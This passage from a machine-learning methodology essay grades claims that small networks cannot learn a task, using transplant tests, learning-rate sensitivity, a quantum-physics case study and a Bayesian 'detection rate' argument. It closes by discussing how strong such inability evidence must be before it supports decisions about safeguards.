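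A network can also lose a good solution because the training steps are too large. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026), a small recurrent network started with weights that computed a set of sums correctly in all 1,555 test cases. Tsiokos trained it on a different target, a prediction that depends on one of the sums. After one update with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, the network was correct in 393, 5 and 518 cases across three seeds. With a learning rate one-tenth as large, it was correct in 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553.

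Adam-type optimizers are especially risky here because their first step moves almost every weight by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. But plain gradient descent also did damage, leaving one seed with 89 correct cases. The transplant test should therefore be run with at least two learning rates. It should compare the objective at the start and end of training, since a brief jump in between may only mean that the first steps were too big.

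### Removing a hint without losing the solution

The pattern for a hint test is Bai and colleagues' multiplication model, which no longer received any worked steps by the end of training.

Tsiokos's results suggest that it is safer to lower the learning rate before removing the hint and to save the weights at every stage, because an intermediate computation can disappear within one update once the loss stops rewarding it. If any saved version solves the task without the hint, the model has enough capacity, even if later training makes it fail.

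A hint can also make a network less accurate. When Tsiokos trained networks to output the sums as well as the prediction, the networks made errors on 473 to 815 of 24,435 inputs, compared with 58 to 328 for networks trained on the prediction alone. In a matched comparison, connecting the sums output to the prediction reduced errors by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The failure of one form of a hint is therefore poor evidence that the network is too small.

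### An example from quantum physics

*Data-Driven Learnability Transition of Measurement-Induced Entanglement* (Qian and Wang, 2025) tests explanations for a failure separately, which few toy-model papers do. Measuring all but two of the quantum bits in a system can leave those two entangled, meaning that describing each one separately does not fully describe their joint state. Qian and Wang trained transformers to predict that joint state from the measurement results. The transformers succeeded when the circuit that prepared the system was shallow and failed when it was deep.

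To test capacity, they trained 15 model sizes, from about 10,000 to 12.6 million parameters. The largest model was never the best, because the error rose again as the models overfitted. To test optimization, they trained for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 500. Even on deep circuits, the training error fell almost to zero, but the error on held-out data did not improve. They also replaced the transformer with two other architectures and tried a different loss, and the failure began at about the same circuit depth each time.

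They call the result a generalization gap, which is a data failure in this report's terms. The near-zero training error is decisive because a network that was too small for its data or stuck in a poor minimum could not produce it. In a separate experiment, the data needed grew slowly with the number of quantum bits for shallow circuits but exponentially for deep ones.

Qian and Wang conclude that the failure is physical and not a product of the learning method, but their tests leave some room for doubt. They report only one initial learning rate, and because each batch contained the whole dataset, 2,000 passes gave only 2,000 updates. Power and colleagues' division network, by comparison, took close to a million steps to generalize after fitting its training data. Qian and Wang's runs are therefore not enough to support the claim "not learned under a tuned search". However, the physical explanation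 has independent support, because a standard method of simulating the circuits on an ordinary computer became computationally demanding at nearly the same depth.

### Three earlier studies, graded

Saparov and colleagues' graph-search result fits the label "not learned under this recipe" because they used 14 seeds per graph size but only one learning rate, and a smaller model solved graphs of up to 41 vertices after longer training. Since their claim is about scale, the obvious next step would be to tune the learning rate separately for each model size.

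The studies of recall in recurrent models need different grades for different architectures. Mamba's failure depended on the learning rate, so capacity can't explain it at the sizes that later succeeded. Hyena still needed far more width after Okpekpe and Orvieto's finer search. That result nearly qualifies as "not learned under a tuned search", but they kept the optimizer and weight decay fixed. The evidence for a capacity limit is strongest for one-layer attention. It failed at every width after tuning, a theorem identifies a bottleneck, and a small change that removes the bottleneck fixed the failure. The result still doesn't qualify as "probably a capacity limit" until someone tries to build or distill a solution at the sizes that failed.

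For compressed computation, the claim that the network lacks capacity is false, because 50 neurons can compute 100 functions in superposition. The absence of superposition under squared error is an objective mismatch. With that loss, all ten of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's seeds learned only half the features. The closest experiment to a transplant, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, started from weights trained on mixed labels. A proper transplant would start from the network trained on fourth-power loss and continue training on squared error. Borobia and colleagues found that networks trained on fourth-power loss have a higher squared error over all outputs than the naive solution, so the loss would probably fall as the superposition disappeared.

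The original positive result also needed a test. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues had suspected that compressed computation might differ subtly from computation in superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) draws the lesson that beating a baseline loss is not enough without checking the mechanism.

### Do the tests cost too much?

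These standards require little computation for most toy models. Abudy and colleagues ran all their gradient-descent transplants on a personal computer in under an hour. The convolutional network in *Show Your Work* took 39 seconds to train, so its 50 trials would take about 33 minutes. Hand construction has also become cheaper, and an AI agent has designed a five-parameter adder for $1.05.

The objection is stronger for large models, where 59 fine-tuning runs may be too expensive. A researcher who cannot afford them can still publish the result at the lowest grade. The weaker claim is appropriate because the expense of more runs does not strengthen the evidence already available.

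### Can anyone prove a negative?

Mathematicians regularly prove that something is impossible. One example is the theorem that three attention heads cannot compute four-bit parity in a one-layer, attention-only model. Failed runs cannot prove that no solution exists, but they can make that conclusion more likely, by an amount that depends on how often the search finds solutions that do exist.

Call that detection rate r, and suppose a capacity limit seemed as likely as not beforehand. After the search fails, the probability of a capacity limit is

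1 / (2 − r)

Here r is the probability that training succeeds when the model has enough capacity for the task. If the、initial probability that the model lacks capacity is 50%, a failure raises it to only 59% when r is 30%, but to 95% when r is 95%. The search by Lan and colleagues never found the solution they had built by hand, so r was close to zero for that task, and thousands of failures gave almost no evidence of a capacity limit.

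Researchers can estimate r on tasks with a known solution at the same size. They can easily generate such tasks by drawing a random network of the same architecture and training a new one to copy its outputs, because the original weights are then a solution. Random networks may be easier to copy than the real task is to learn, especially if the task resembles parity, so similar tasks with hand-built solutions are a better check. If the search succeeds on 59 out of 59 tasks with known solutions, r is at least 95% at 95% confidence.

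### If only learnability matters

Allen-Zhu's remark that "existence is cheap; learnability is everything" is good advice for someone choosing an architecture, who gains little from a solution that ordinary training never finds. The two lower grades are enough for that person because both are claims about learnability.

Whether a model can learn a task depends on the training recipe, and recipes change, as they did for Bai and colleagues' multiplication model. Someone who says that a model "can't learn" a task, without naming the recipe, is predicting that every training method people might invent will fail. The capacity question matters because only a failure caused by a proved limit is one that no new recipe can fix.

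### How strong does a safety claim need to be?

The grade a claim needs depends on what happens if it is wrong:

| Use of the claim | Lowest adequate grade |
|---|---|
| Choosing the size of the next toy model | Not learned under this recipe |
| Forecasting what similar training will produce in the near future | Not learned under a tuned search |
| Relaxing one safeguard while others remain | Probably a capacity limit |
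| Relying on the inability as the only safeguard | Proved capacity limit that covers the deployed model |

The third row can be illustrated with the earlier example, in which trust is justified only if the claim has less than a 1 in 21 chance of being wrong. If the odds start out even, a failed search meets that standard only if its detection rate is above 95%. Few toy-model studies measure a detection rate.

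A grade applies only to the model and task in the study, even when it rests on a proof. For a deployed model, a tuned attempt to draw out the ability from it is better evidence than a theorem about a toy model. Developers would have to repeat the attempt whenever they change the training recipe or give the model more computation before it answers.
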